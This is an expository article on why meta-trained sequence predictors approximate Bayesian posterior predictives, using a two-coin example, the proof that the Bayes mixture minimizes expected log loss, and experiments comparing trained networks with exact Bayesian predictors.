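# Meta-trained sequence predictors as approximate Bayesian posterior predictives

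## Background: sequence prediction, log loss and Bayes' rule

A sequence predictor takes the beginning of a sequence and assigns a probability to every symbol that could come next. A language model, for example, predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far, which is called the context. A meta-trained sequence predictor is a neural network trained on sequences from many different random processes, without labels showing which process produced each sequence. Under precise mathematical conditions, the network learns to make the same predictions as a Bayesian statistician who knows all the processes and how frequent each one is, but must infer from the sequence which process is generating it.

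To introduce most of the terms, suppose someone has two bent coins, one that lands heads with probability 0.8 and another that lands heads with probability 0.2. The owner picks one with probability 1/2 each, keeps the choice secret, and tosses it repeatedly. Before each toss, a forecaster states a probability of heads. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) uses this pair of coins in its simplest test of trained networks.

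### Forecasts and log loss

Write $x_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ for all the tokens before it. A predictor $q$ supplies a number $q(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ for each possible next token, and these numbers add up to one. Multiplying the forecasts along a sequence gives a probability for the whole sequence:

$$q(x_{1:n}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} q(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

Conversely, given a probability for every sequence, we can recover the forecasts by division, since $q(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = q(x_{1:t})/q(x_{<t})$. A predictor and a distribution over sequences are therefore equivalent.

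Log loss is the usual score for such forecasts, and language-model training minimizes it. At each step it equals $-\log_2 q(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, where $q(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the predictor gave to the outcome that occurred. The loss on a sequence is the sum over its steps, measured in bits because the logarithm is base 2. A forecast of 0.5 gives a loss of one bit whichever way the coin lands. A forecast of 0.8 for heads gives a loss of 0.32 bits if the coin lands heads and 2.32 bits if it lands tails. The loss is infinite if something happens that the predictor gave zero probability, so a predictor with low log loss has to give some probability to everything that might occur.

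A technique called arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a file compressor. As the review *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026) explains, the length of the compressed file in bits equals the predictor's log loss on the file, up to a small constant, so better prediction produces shorter files.

Even a perfect forecaster pays something, because coins are random. If the true distribution is $P$, the lowest expected log loss that any predictor can reach is the entropy of $P$:

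$$H(P) = -\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x).$$

For the 0.8 coin that comes to 0.722 bits per toss, and only a forecaster who announces 0.8 every time gets there. A forecaster who uses some other distribution $Q$ pays a surplus, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $P$ to $Q$:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.8, forecasting 0.5 adds 0.278 bits per toss to the expected log loss, and forecasting 0.2 adds 1.2 bits. The order of the arguments matters. Forecasting 0.8 for a fair coin adds 0.322 bits, compared with 0.278 for forecasting 0.5 for the 0.8 coin.

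### The Bayes mixture

All of this assumed that the forecaster had settled on a distribution. In the two-coin game the trouble is that there are two candidates. Call each random process that can generate a sequence a *task*, written $\tau$, and write $P_\tau$ for its distribution over sequences. The *prior* $w(\tau)$ is the probability of drawing that task, here 1/2 for each coin. Averaging the tasks' distributions with the prior as weights gives the *Bayes mixture*:

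$$\xi(x_{1:n}) = \sum_\tau w(\tau)\,P_\tau(x_{1:n}).$$

Two heads in a row have probability 0.64 under the 0.8 coin and 0.04 under the other, so their probability under the mixture is $\tfrac12(0.64 + 0.04) = 0.34$. Three heads in a row have probability $\tfrac12(0.512 + 0.008) = 0.26$ under the mixture. Dividing the second probability by the first, as above, gives the mixture's forecast of heads after two heads, $0.26/0.34 = 0.765$.

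Bayes' rule leads to the same number by a route that makes the reasoning easier to follow. It replaces the prior with the *posterior*, the probability of each task after the tokens so far:

$$w(\tau \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{w(\tau)\,P_\tau(x_{<t})}{\xi(x_{<t})}.$$

After two heads the posterior on the 0.8 coin is $0.64/0.68 = 0.941$, which leaves 0.059 for the 0.2 coin. The forecast is then the average of what each coin would do, with the posterior as weights. This is the *posterior predictive*:

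$$\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\tau w(\tau \mid x_{<t})\,P_\tau(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

and here it equals $0.941 \times 0.8 + 0.059 \times 0.2 = 0.765$ again.

The mixture's forecast changes as tosses are observed, although its prior weights are fixed. The weights apply to the probabilities of entire sequences, so after some tosses the coin that made them more probable dominates the sum. In this game, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin by four, and each tail divides them by four. The mixture therefore forecasts 0.5, the average of 0.2 and 0.8, only when heads and tails are level, as they are before the first toss. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) caution against misreading "mixture" as a fixed average of the coins' forecasts.

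The posterior predictive also depends on the prior. Suppose the owner had instead picked a coin whose bias was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The sum over tasks becomes an integral, and after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses the posterior predictive probability of heads is $(h+1)/(n+2)$, which is Laplace's rule of succession. After two heads in two tosses, this gives 0.75. The table compares predictions under the two priors for a few short contexts.

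| Tosses so far | Posterior on the 0.8 coin | Forecast of heads, two-coin prior | Forecast of heads, uniform prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| H | 0.800 | 0.680 | 0.667 |
| HH | 0.941 | 0.765 | 0.750 |
| HHT | 0.800 | 0.680 | 0.600 |
| HHTT | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| HHHHHHHH | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.900 |

The forecasts are close after one or two tosses. After eight heads they differ more, because the two-coin prior puts no weight on any bias above 0.8, and Bayes' rule cannot move weight onto a task that started with none. The tasks with positive prior probability form the *support* of the prior, and every forecast the mixture makes is an average over them. Using the right prior reduces the loss. Feder and Urbanke calculated that on tosses of the 0.2 and 0.8 coins, the exact predictor loses about 2.29 bits less over 256 predictions with the two-coin prior than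 with the uniform prior.

The order of the tosses does not affect either forecast. HHT, HTH and THH are equally probable, which makes the sequence *exchangeable*, and they lead to the same posterior. A forecaster therefore needs to keep only the counts of heads and tails. A summary like this, which contains everything needed to compute the posterior, is a *sufficient statistic*.

### The price of not knowing the task

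Not knowing the coin at the start adds little to the mixture's loss. The mixture is a sum of non-negative terms, so it is at least as large as any one of them: $\xi(x_{1:n}) \ge w(\tau)\,P_\tau(x_{1:n})$ for every task $\tau$. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total loss exceeds that of a forecaster who uses the right task from the start by at most $\log_2 (1/w(\tau))$ bits. For two equally likely coins, this is one bit, regardless of the number of tosses. A forecaster who always predicted 0.5 would lose about 71 bits more over 256 tosses than one who knew the coin. In *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, Hutter derives from the same inequality that the mixture's forecasts converge to those of the true process with probability one. This guarantee requires the true process to be among the candidates.

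A predictor's *regret* is its expected log loss minus that of a predictor told which task is running. Some regret is unavoidable when a predictor has to infer the task, so *excess loss* is often a more useful measure. Excess loss is the predictor's expected log loss minus that of the Bayes mixture, and when the tasks come from the prior, it equals the KL divergence from the mixture to the predictor.

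Regret and excess loss already differ over two tosses. A forecaster who knows the coin expects to lose 1.44 bits, the Bayes mixture 1.90, and a forecaster who always announces 0.5 loses 2. The constant forecaster's regret is therefore 0.56 bits. Of this, 0.46 bits comes from not knowing the coin, which the mixture loses as well, and only the remaining 0.10 is excess loss. A network's regret can be high just because the inference problem is hard, but high excess loss means that its forecasts are worse than its information allows.

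### Meta-training

For two coins the mixture is easy to compute. For most interesting collections of tasks it is not, since the sum may run over an astronomical number of candidates, and for text nobody can even list them. Meta-training avoids the sum altogether. It needs only a way of producing sample sequences, and it repeats a short loop:

1. Draw a task from the prior. In the example, pick one of the two coins.
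2. Draw a sequence from that task, by tossing the coin some number of times.
3. Run the network along the sequence, add up the log loss of its forecasts, and adjust its weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Each pass starts with a new task and the network's memory cleared. In Ortega and colleagues' version, the network processes a batch of sequences before each weight adjustment. They trained their coin predictor, a recurrent network of 20 LSTM cells (units with a built-in memory), on 1,000 batches of 100 sequences, each ten tosses long.

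Neither the network's input nor the loss includes the task's identity, so the network can learn about the task only from the sequence itself. If every training sequence came from the 0.8 coin, the network could minimize its expected loss by always predicting 0.8. With two coins, the best constant forecast is 0.5, which has an expected loss of one bit per toss, and the network can do better only by using earlier tosses as evidence about the coin. The Bayes mixture has the lowest expected loss of any predictor because the training loop draws its sequences from that mixture.

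The predictor learns in two ways. During training, its weights change slowly, over thousands or millions of sequences. Each sequence has its own freshly drawn task, so nothing in one sequence reveals which coin the next will use. The weights can accumulate only what the sequences have in common: that there are two coins, that their biases are 0.2 and 0.8, and that both are equally frequent. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the forecasts still change from toss to toss because the tosses are part of the input. This fast adaptation through the context is called *in-context learning*. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) calls the slow process the outer loop and the fast one the inner loop.

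An experiment by Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues (2016), in *One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*, separates what a network stores in its weights from what it keeps in memory. Their network received images of handwritten characters one at a time and had to name the class of each, receiving the correct answer one step later. Every episode used five classes, and the experimenters reshuffled the labels between episodes, so a character labelled 3 in one episode might be labelled 5 in another. Storing the labels in the weights was therefore useless, so the network had to keep them in memory and use its weights to store a method for learning new ones.

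After 100,000 training episodes, Santoro and colleagues froze the weights and tested the network on characters from outside the training set. It was right 82.8% of the time on the second appearance of a class and 98.1% on the tenth. A feedforward network, which has no memory of earlier labels, stayed near 20%, the accuracy of random guessing. On the first appearance of a class, when no label was available, the network with memory still scored 36.4%. The researchers attributed this to educated guessing, since a character that matches nothing in memory is less likely to have a label already in use.

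### Where the idea came from

This account draws on two lines of work that for a long time had little to do with each other. The first is the theory of Bayesian sequence prediction. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed extrapolating strings of symbols with a prior that favours those a universal computer can produce from short programs. Hutter later proved convergence and loss bounds for mixtures over any countable class of processes that contains the true one. This theory specified what an ideal predictor would do, but Solomonoff's version cannot be computed exactly. The second is the engineering of networks that learn to learn. Santoro and colleagues credit Hochreiter and co-workers with proposing in 2001 that a network with memory could acquire a learning procedure by training on many tasks, and with showing that such networks could learn unfamiliar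 quadratic functions from a few samples. A 2019 report by Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind joined the two by recasting the training loop as a way to estimate the Bayesian's expected loss by sampling. This turns a hard problem of probabilistic inference into curve fitting, which neural networks already did well.

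## Why minimizing next-token loss yields the Bayes mixture

The meta-training loop never explicitly applies Bayes' rule, but there is a short proof that the Bayes mixture has the lowest expected loss. Ortega and colleagues present this proof in a form that later papers on meta-training have largely kept.

### The proof

Let $q$ be any predictor. Its expected loss over $n$ tokens is an average over two random draws, first the task and then the sequence:

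$$L(q) = \sum_\tau w(\tau) \sum_{x_{1:n}} P_\tau(x_{1:n})\,\bigl[-\log_2 q(x_{1:n})\bigr].$$

The loss in square brackets depends on the sequence but not on the task, because the predictor never receives the task's identity. We can therefore exchange the two sums and collect everything that multiplies the loss on a given sequence:

$$L(q) = -\sum_{x_{1:n}} \Bigl(\sum_\tau w(\tau) P_\tau(x_{1:n})\Bigr) \log_2 q(x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{x_{1:n}} \xi(x_{1:n}) \log_2 q(x_{1:n}).$$

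The inner sum is the Bayes mixture $\xi$, and the whole expression is the cross-entropy of $q$ from $\xi$. The individual tasks have dropped out. Adding and subtracting $\log_2 \xi(x_{1:n})$ splits the loss into two parts:

$$L(q) = H(\xi) + D(\xi\,\|\,q).$$

No choice of predictor changes the entropy $H(\xi)$. Training can only reduce the KL divergence, which is the excess loss.

Gibbs' inequality puts the minimum of that divergence at zero. It rests on the fact that $\ln z \le z - 1$, with equality only at $z = 1$. Substituting $z = q(x)/\xi(x)$ and averaging over the sequences that the mixture can produce gives

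$$-D(\xi\,\|\,q)\ln 2 = \sum_{x:\,\xi(x)>0} \xi(x) \ln\frac{q(x)}{\xi(x)} \;\le \sum_{x:\,\xi(x)>0} \bigl(q(x) - \xi(x)\bigr) \;\le\; 1 - 1 = 0.$$

So the divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if $q(x) = \xi(x)$ for all of those sequences, which makes the Bayes mixture the unique minimizer. The argument does not require $q$ to be a neural network. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) states the corresponding theorem for all measurable prediction rules, which in practice means any rule one could specify.

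The result so far concerns whole sequences, while a network forecasts one token at a time. Two distributions that agree on full sequences also agree on their beginnings, since the probability of a beginning is the sum over its continuations. Dividing as in the chain rule then gives the optimal forecast:

$$q(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{\xi(x_{1:t})}{\xi(x_{<t})} = \frac{\sum_\tau w(\tau) P_\tau(x_{<t}) P_\tau(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\xi(x_{<t})} = \sum_\tau w(\tau \mid x_{<t})\, P_\tau(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

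This is the posterior predictive. The posterior weights appear because $w(\tau)P_\tau(x_{<t})/\xi(x_{<t})$ is exactly what Bayes' rule assigns to task $\tau$.

The excess loss also breaks up by context:

$$D(\xi\,\|\,q) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \sum_{x_{<t}} \xi(x_{<t})\; D\bigl(\xi(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\,\big\|\,q(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\bigr).$$

Each context adds a penalty for the forecast made there, weighted by how often the context occurs in training. No penalty is negative, so the total is zero only if every forecast is right. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) proves the theorem one context at a time, by finding the forecast that minimizes the expected log loss in that context.

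### A check on two tosses

Over two tosses of the 0.8 and 0.2 coins, the mixture's expected loss is 1.90 bits, against 2 bits for a forecaster that always assigns heads probability 1/2. The mixture's loss is its entropy. HH and TT have probability 0.34 each, and HT and TH 0.16 each, which gives $2(0.34 \times 1.556 + 0.16 \times 2.644) = 1.904$ bits. The difference between the two losses equals the KL divergence of the mixture from the forecaster's distribution, $0.68\log_2(0.34/0.25) + 0.32\log_2(0.16/0.25) = 0.096$ bits.

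All of this excess comes from the second toss, since both forecasters predict 1/2 on the first. The table also includes two other ways to make the second forecast.

| Predictor | Probability that toss 2 repeats toss 1 | Expected loss, two tosses | Excess loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 1/2 | 0.500 | 2.000 bits | 0.096 bits |
| Picks the likelier coin and uses its bias | 0.800 | 1.962 bits | 0.058 bits |
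| Laplace's rule (uniform prior) | 0.667 | 1.905 bits | 0.001 bits |
| Bayes mixture | 0.680 | 1.904 bits | 0 |

A forecaster who picks the likelier coin is right 80% of the time, but still has more than half the excess loss of one who ignores the first toss, because log loss penalizes overconfidence in the other 20% of cases. Averaging over the coins avoids this penalty. Laplace's rule uses the wrong prior but has almost no excess loss here, so a small excess loss on short sequences is weak evidence about which prior a network has learned.

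### Training data already follow Bayes' rule

Ortega and colleagues also interpret the result without information theory. Suppose the training loop has produced 10,000 sequences, half from each coin. About 3,200 sequences from the 0.8 coin (64% of 5,000) and 200 from the 0.2 coin (4% of 5,000) begin with two heads. Of these 3,400 sequences, 94.1% come from the 0.8 coin, which is that coin's posterior probability after HH. The next toss is heads in about 2,560 of the first group and 40 of the second. That makes 2,600 out of 3,400, or 0.765, which is the posterior predictive probability of heads.

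We can obtain these frequencies without computing a posterior. Keeping only the sequences with a given beginning weights the tasks as Bayes' rule would, because a task that makes the beginning more probable contributes more of those sequences. In general, the training token that follows a context $x_{<t}$ is a random draw from $\xi(\cdot \mid x_{<t})$. Ortega and colleagues call such data Bayes-filtered.

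Training is a regression problem in which the network fits its forecasts to noisy targets, each a single observed token. In a given context, its average log loss is lowest when its forecast matches how often each token follows.

A table of counts would work as well as a network for two tosses. But there are about $10^{77}$ possible sequences of 256 tosses, so almost every long context in a training set appears only once, and a table would have no counts for a new one. A network has to apply what it learns from one context to others. The structure of the task can help. Only the counts of heads and tails matter in the coin game, so 256 tosses require far fewer distinct forecasts than there are contexts. Ortega and colleagues point out that without such symmetries the number of distinct forecasts grows exponentially with sequence length.

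The trained predictor is called *amortized* because the computationally intensive part of inference happens once, during training, and each later forecast takes a single pass through the network.

### How much the mixture loses to a predictor that knows the task

The background section's bound on this difference follows from $\xi(x_{1:n}) \ge w(\tau)P_\tau(x_{1:n})$. Written out for a single sequence, it is

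$$-\log_2 \xi(x_{1:n}) + \log_2 P_\tau(x_{1:n}) \;\le\; \log_2 \frac{1}{w(\tau)}.$$

This bound holds for every sequence the task can produce, so it also holds for the expected regret. Dividing the bound by $n$ shows that the average regret per token falls at least as fast as $1/n$.

Ortega and colleagues print the per-token version with $\frac{1}{t}\log P(\theta^*)$ on the right, where $\theta^*$ is the true task, but this term is missing a minus sign. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the printed inequality would mean that the mixture matches or beats a forecaster who knows the task, on every sequence. Two heads in a row are a counterexample. The mixture loses 1.56 bits on them, and the 0.8 coin's forecasts lose 0.64. The difference of 0.91 bits is within the correct bound of one bit, but the misprinted bound would require it to be minus one or lower.

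The bound grows slowly with the number of tasks. With a million equally likely tasks, the mixture loses at most 20 bits more than a forecaster who knew the task, whether the sequence has a hundred tokens or a billion. The argument must change when the prior is continuous, because no single bias then has positive probability. Under the uniform prior, a particular sequence of $n$ tosses with $h$ heads has mixture probability $1/\bigl((n+1)\binom{n}{h}\bigr)$. No coin can give it probability higher than $1/\binom{n}{h}$, because all $\binom{n}{h}$ sequences with $h$ heads are equally probable and their probabilities sum to at most one. The regret is therefore at most $\log_2(n+1)$ bits, or about 8 bits for 256 tosses. This bound grows with the number of tosses, but the regret per toss goes to zero.

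Hutter turns the bound on the loss into a bound on the forecasts. The expected number of steps at which the mixture's forecast differs from the true task's by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $\ln(1/w(\tau))/\varepsilon^2$. For two equally likely coins and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this bound is about 69 tosses, however long the sequence.

These guarantees cover forecasts, but the posterior over tasks can behave differently. If two tasks generate identical sequences, no amount of data shifts posterior weight between them, though the forecasts do not suffer. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) proves, under assumptions that the tasks differ enough in what they produce, that the posterior concentrates on the true task exponentially fast as the number of examples in the context grows. In the coin game, each toss adds an average of 1.2 bits to the log odds in favour of the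 right coin.

### What the theorem requires of training

The theorem identifies the best of all possible predictors, but a trained network matches it only under certain conditions. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) lists three: the model is arbitrarily powerful, training reaches the optimum, and the error from having a finite sample is negligible. The proof also requires the context to have positive probability under the training distribution.

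Whole families of networks fail realizability, the condition that some setting of the weights reproduces the mixture. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, prove that a memoryless predictor, one whose forecast at each step ignores the earlier tokens, cannot in general converge to the mixture's forecasts. In the coin game it can do no better than the constant forecast of 1/2. Making the network larger does not help, because it still lacks information about the past. The same argument applies to a predictor that sees only the last $k$ tokens, although Genewein and colleagues expect a longer window to give a better approximation. Memory is necessary but not sufficient, because a network must also be able to compute the right forecast from what it retains.

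A large sample is necessary because training minimizes the average loss over the sequences drawn, while the theorem concerns the expected loss. If the predictor is unrestricted, the average loss over $N$ distinct training sequences is lowest when it assigns probability $1/N$ to each of them and zero to everything else, which makes its loss on any new sequence infinite. The average loss approaches the expected loss as the sample grows, but for long sequences no sample comes close to covering the possibilities, so the result depends on how the network generalizes from the training sequences. The number of distinct tasks in the sample also matters, because a few recurring tasks form a narrower prior than the one they were drawn from.

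Training must also find the global minimum, and the proof doesn't ensure that gradient descent will. Ortega and colleagues call convergence to the global minimum "a very strong assumption". If a network stops short, its excess loss over the minimum limits how far its forecasts can be from the mixture's on average.

Finally, the context must lie within the support of the training distribution. Suppose one coin always lands heads, the other always lands tails, and the trained network is given the context HT. Neither coin can produce HT, so the posterior is zero divided by zero, and the training loss never included a forecast from that context. *Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry et al., 2024) gives an example from a small formal language in which every training string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Two models can match this distribution exactly and still continue "abaa"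 differently, because that string has zero probability in training. Contexts longer than any training sequence raise the same problem, even in the coin game, where every sequence up to the training length has positive probability.

Low average loss only weakly constrains a network's predictions on contexts that are possible but rare. The context-by-context formula weights each penalty by the context's frequency, so an extra bit of loss on a context found in one training sequence out of a million raises the network's excess loss by only a millionth of a bit. Reizinger and colleagues prove a version of this for prompts made of worked examples. Their training distribution is a mixture of hidden Markov models, whose output depends on an unseen state that changes from step to step. For any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$ and any sufficiently long prompt, they construct a predictor that is within $\varepsilon$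 of the mixture in KL divergence but ranks the wrong answer first.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) argues for taking the Bayesian account seriously at large scale because models get closer to the Bayesian ideal as they improve, even though large models may miss the optimum. On average over the training distribution, this follows from the identity $L(q) = H(\xi) + D(\xi\,\|\,q)$, so any reduction in expected loss reduces the divergence. But the forecast need not improve on every prompt, and the unusual prompts on which people often test a model carry the least weight in the average.

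### Why log loss, and what squared error gives instead

A predictor trained with a different loss may learn to report something other than the posterior predictive. Hutter works out the best report for several losses when the outcome is 0 or 1. Suppose heads counts as 1 and the context is HH, where the mixture's probability of heads is 0.765. Under log loss the best report is 0.765, which can be used directly as the probability of heads. Two other losses give reports that can't be used this way. Under absolute error the best report is 1, because the best policy is to name the likelier outcome with full confidence. Under a loss based on the Hellinger distance (another measure of the difference between two distributions), it is 0.914.

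Minimizing squared error also gives 0.765 here, because the minimizer is always the mean of the outcome, and the mean of a variable that is 0 or 1 is the probability of a 1. The same holds for a larger vocabulary if the network outputs one number per token and the target is 1 for the token that occurred and 0 for all the others.

Squared error and log loss lead to different forecasts when the target is a quantity or a vector with fewer numbers than there are tokens. If the posterior is evenly split between a task that produces 0 and a task that produces 10, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 5, which neither task produces. Under log loss, the best forecast gives 0 and 10 probability 1/2 each. Language models represent tokens as vectors called embeddings, and *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) proves that the best prediction of the next token's embedding under squared error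 is the probability-weighted average of all the embeddings. Different distributions can have the same average, so the average generally does not determine the full forecast.

Experiments on regression often use squared error, so they test only whether the network outputs the mean of the posterior predictive. Suppose that $y = \beta x + \text{noise}$, where the noise and the prior on the slope $\beta$ are both normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the context holds one example, $x = 1$ and $y = 2$. The posterior on the slope then has mean 1 and variance 1/2. A network trained to optimality on squared error outputs 1 when given $x = 1$ again. This is already a Bayesian answer, halfway between the observed value and the prior mean, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes networks trained on such tasks as learning how much to rely on their examples. The posterior predictive also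 has a variance, here 1.5, which the network does not output. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this loss of information by dividing the range of $y$ from −5 to 5 into 41 bins. The network then predicts which of 41 tokens comes next, so they can train it with log loss and compare its output distribution with the exact one.

### Is the result trivial?

Any distribution over sequences is a Bayes mixture of some kind, so a sceptic can accept every step of the proof and still find it empty. One can treat the whole distribution as a single task with prior probability one. One can also treat each complete sequence as a separate task that produces it with certainty, and use the sequence's probability as the task's prior. In the coin game with three tosses, HHH would then be a task with prior 0.26 and HHT a task with prior 0.08. After two heads, only these two tasks remain possible, and the forecast of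 heads is $0.26/(0.26 + 0.08) = 0.765$, as before. The mixture of two coins is a third description of the same distribution. All three descriptions give the same forecasts and the same training loss, because the loss depends only on $\xi$.

More natural decompositions can be equally hard to tell apart. Laplace's rule is the forecast under a uniform prior on a coin's bias, but it also follows from an urn that starts with one red and one blue ball, where someone repeatedly draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour. The urn has no hidden bias. De Finetti's theorem connects the two descriptions by showing that any infinite exchangeable sequence of 0s and 1s is a mixture of coin tosses, with a unique prior on the bias. *Pre-training and in-context learning IS Bayesian inference a la De Finetti* (2024) bases its account of in-context learning on this theorem. A sceptic would take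 the theorem to confirm only that exchangeable data have a Bayesian description, whatever mechanism produced them.

*On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality* shows that for any predictor, some Bayesian predictor matches its performance up to a term that grows only logarithmically with sequence length. If a suitable prior exists for almost any behaviour, calling a network Bayesian after observing its behaviour rules out very little.

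The objection is correct when someone chooses the prior after seeing the forecasts. It does not apply when the experimenter wrote the program that generated the training data, because the mixture is then known before training begins and determines the forecast for every context in its support. After eight heads, a network trained on the two coins should forecast 0.800, and one trained on uniformly drawn coins should forecast 0.900. If the second network forecast 0.800, it would be wrong, even though some other prior would justify that forecast.

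Agarwal and colleagues built such a test from random one-to-one pairings of 20 symbols with 20 symbols. Each sequence uses a new pairing and reveals it one pair at a time. After $k-1$ pairs, the next symbol's partner is equally likely to be any of the $21-k$ unused symbols, so the correct probability is 1/20 at the start and 1/11 after nine pairs. A model could not produce these probabilities by recalling pairings from training, because there are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible pairings and only 100,000 training sequences. Models could also fail the test. Feedforward networks missed the correct probabilities by orders of magnitude, while transformers of comparable size came close.

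Matching forecasts show that a network has learned $\xi$, but not that it divides the world into two coins or represents coins at all, because $\xi$ can be decomposed in more than one way. Ordinary text is harder to test on, since no one can write down the prior, and a critic can always suspect that a proposed prior was chosen to fit the data. Tests of language models therefore have to rely on properties that every mixture in some broad class would share.

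The theorem also does not specify how a network computes its forecasts. Agarwal and colleagues restrict their claim to the function from inputs to outputs, and they distinguish it from the claim that a network holds a posterior over its weights. In the coin game, a network could produce the same forecasts, and so the same loss, by counting heads and tails, by multiplying the odds by four after each head, or by some quite different method. *TabMosaic* (2026), which applies the idea to tables of data, describes the model as averaging over the hidden task without inferring it explicitly. Networks with identical forecasts can also differ internally. Ortega and colleagues note that training runs from different random starting points can produce different systems of memory states, some of which use separate states for histories that call for the same forecast. As *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained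 Neural Networks* acknowledges, the theory also does not predict the order in which a network learns, because it describes only the predictor at the minimum of the loss.

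## How closely trained networks match exact Bayesian predictors

By the theorem, the Bayesian posterior predictive has the lowest expected loss, but only experiments can show how close ordinary training comes to it. These experiments need tasks whose posterior predictive can be computed, which rules out ordinary text. A good test also needs a plausible wrong predictor that would score visibly worse than the exact one. Two tosses of the bent coins would be too few, because Laplace's rule predicts them almost as well as the Bayes mixture does.

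Excess loss limits how far a network's forecasts can be from the exact ones. A common measure of that distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two forecasts give to the same event. For a coin, it is just the difference between the two stated probabilities of heads. Pinsker's inequality relates it to the KL divergence $D$, here in bits:

$$\mathrm{TV}^2 \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,D.$$

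If a network's average loss exceeds the exact Bayesian predictor's by 0.01 bits per token, the root-mean-square difference between their predicted probabilities is at most 0.06. If the excess is 0.0001 bits per token, the difference is at most 0.006.

### Coins, dice and slot machines

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compares trained networks with exact Bayesian solutions on ten prediction tasks and four gambling tasks. Every episode lasts 20 steps and starts with a fresh draw of the hidden parameters. Three prediction tasks use a coin, each with a different prior on its bias. Three more use a three-sided die, two use waiting times with an unknown average, and two use normally distributed numbers with an unknown mean.

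In all ten, Bayes' rule reduces to a little arithmetic. The coin tasks take their priors from the Beta family, whose two parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ work like $\alpha$ heads and $\beta$ tails observed before the first toss. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the exact forecast of heads is

$$\frac{\alpha+h}{\alpha+\beta+h+t}.$$

Beta(1,1) is the uniform prior, for which the formula becomes Laplace's rule. Another of the study's priors, Beta(1,5), favours tails. After two heads, it predicts heads with probability 3/8, compared with 3/4 under the uniform prior.

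The network for each prediction task had a layer of 32 LSTM cells between two ordinary layers and trained for ten million steps. Mikulik and colleagues then gave the network and the exact predictor the same 500 episodes, added up the KL divergence between their forecasts over the 20 steps, and averaged over episodes. Because the episodes came from the training distribution, this average estimates the network's excess loss. They repeated the training ten times per task from different random weights and found the networks' behaviour virtually indistinguishable from the exact predictor's. However, the tasks are small. Predicting 20 coin tosses requires only 210 different forecasts, one for each pair of head and tail counts that can arise before a toss.

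The gambling tasks are two-armed bandits. On each turn the player pulls one of two levers with unknown payoffs, and later rewards count for less than earlier ones. A good player sometimes pulls the lever with the worse record to learn more about it. Mikulik and colleagues used Gittins indices as the benchmark. A lever's index is a score that depends only on its own record and includes the value of what further pulls might reveal. The benchmark player always pulls the lever with the higher index. Gittins' optimality theorem covers play with no fixed last turn, so over 20 turns this player is very strong but not provably optimal.

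In the bandit tasks, the networks had 256 LSTM cells and learned by reinforcement learning to maximize reward, so the theorem about log loss does not apply. Bayes-optimal play here means getting the highest average reward under the prior. The trained networks received almost exactly the same reward as the Bayes-optimal benchmark. This is weaker evidence than matching forecasts, because two players can receive the same reward while pulling different levers. Mikulik and colleagues compared rewards because a bandit can have several optimal policies.

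The study also provides evidence on whether gradient descent finds the minimum. At regular intervals during training, the researchers measured how much the ten networks for a task differed from each other and from the exact solution. The networks behaved differently early on but all converged to the Bayesian solution. Forecasts at some steps of the episode became accurate before others. Ortega and colleagues called it a very strong assumption that training reaches the minimum, but it seems to hold in practice, at least for tasks of this size.

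Mikulik and colleagues also replaced the LSTM with feedforward networks that received only a window of recent steps. Short windows hurt performance badly, as expected, since an exact predictor needs memory. Lengthening the window to the whole episode restored almost all of the performance on the die tasks and one of the normal tasks. On other tasks the gains levelled off earlier, so access to the full history was not always enough to restore performance.

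### Coins that change without warning

Genewein and colleagues made the inference harder by replacing the coin at hidden moments. Each sequence of 256 tosses consists of segments with separately drawn biases. The predictor has to infer from the tosses alone whether a run of tails is due to chance or to the start of a new segment. A switch can occur between any two consecutive tosses, so there are $2^{255}$ possible arrangements of switches, and the exact forecast averages over all those with positive prior probability.

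For some switching priors, an algorithm can compute this average quickly. Its basic component is the Krichevsky-Trofimov (KT) estimator, the exact predictor for a single coin with a Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, it predicts heads with probability $(h+\tfrac12)/(n+1)$.

Partition Tree Weighting (PTW) extends this to a coin that may change. Under its prior, the coin stays the same throughout with probability 1/2. Otherwise it changes at the midpoint, and the same rule then applies separately to each half, each quarter and so on. If $x$ is a sequence of $2^d$ tosses with halves $x'$ and $x''$, its probability under the mixture is

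$$\mathrm{PTW}_d(x) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KT}(x) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{PTW}_{d-1}(x')\,\mathrm{PTW}_{d-1}(x'').$$

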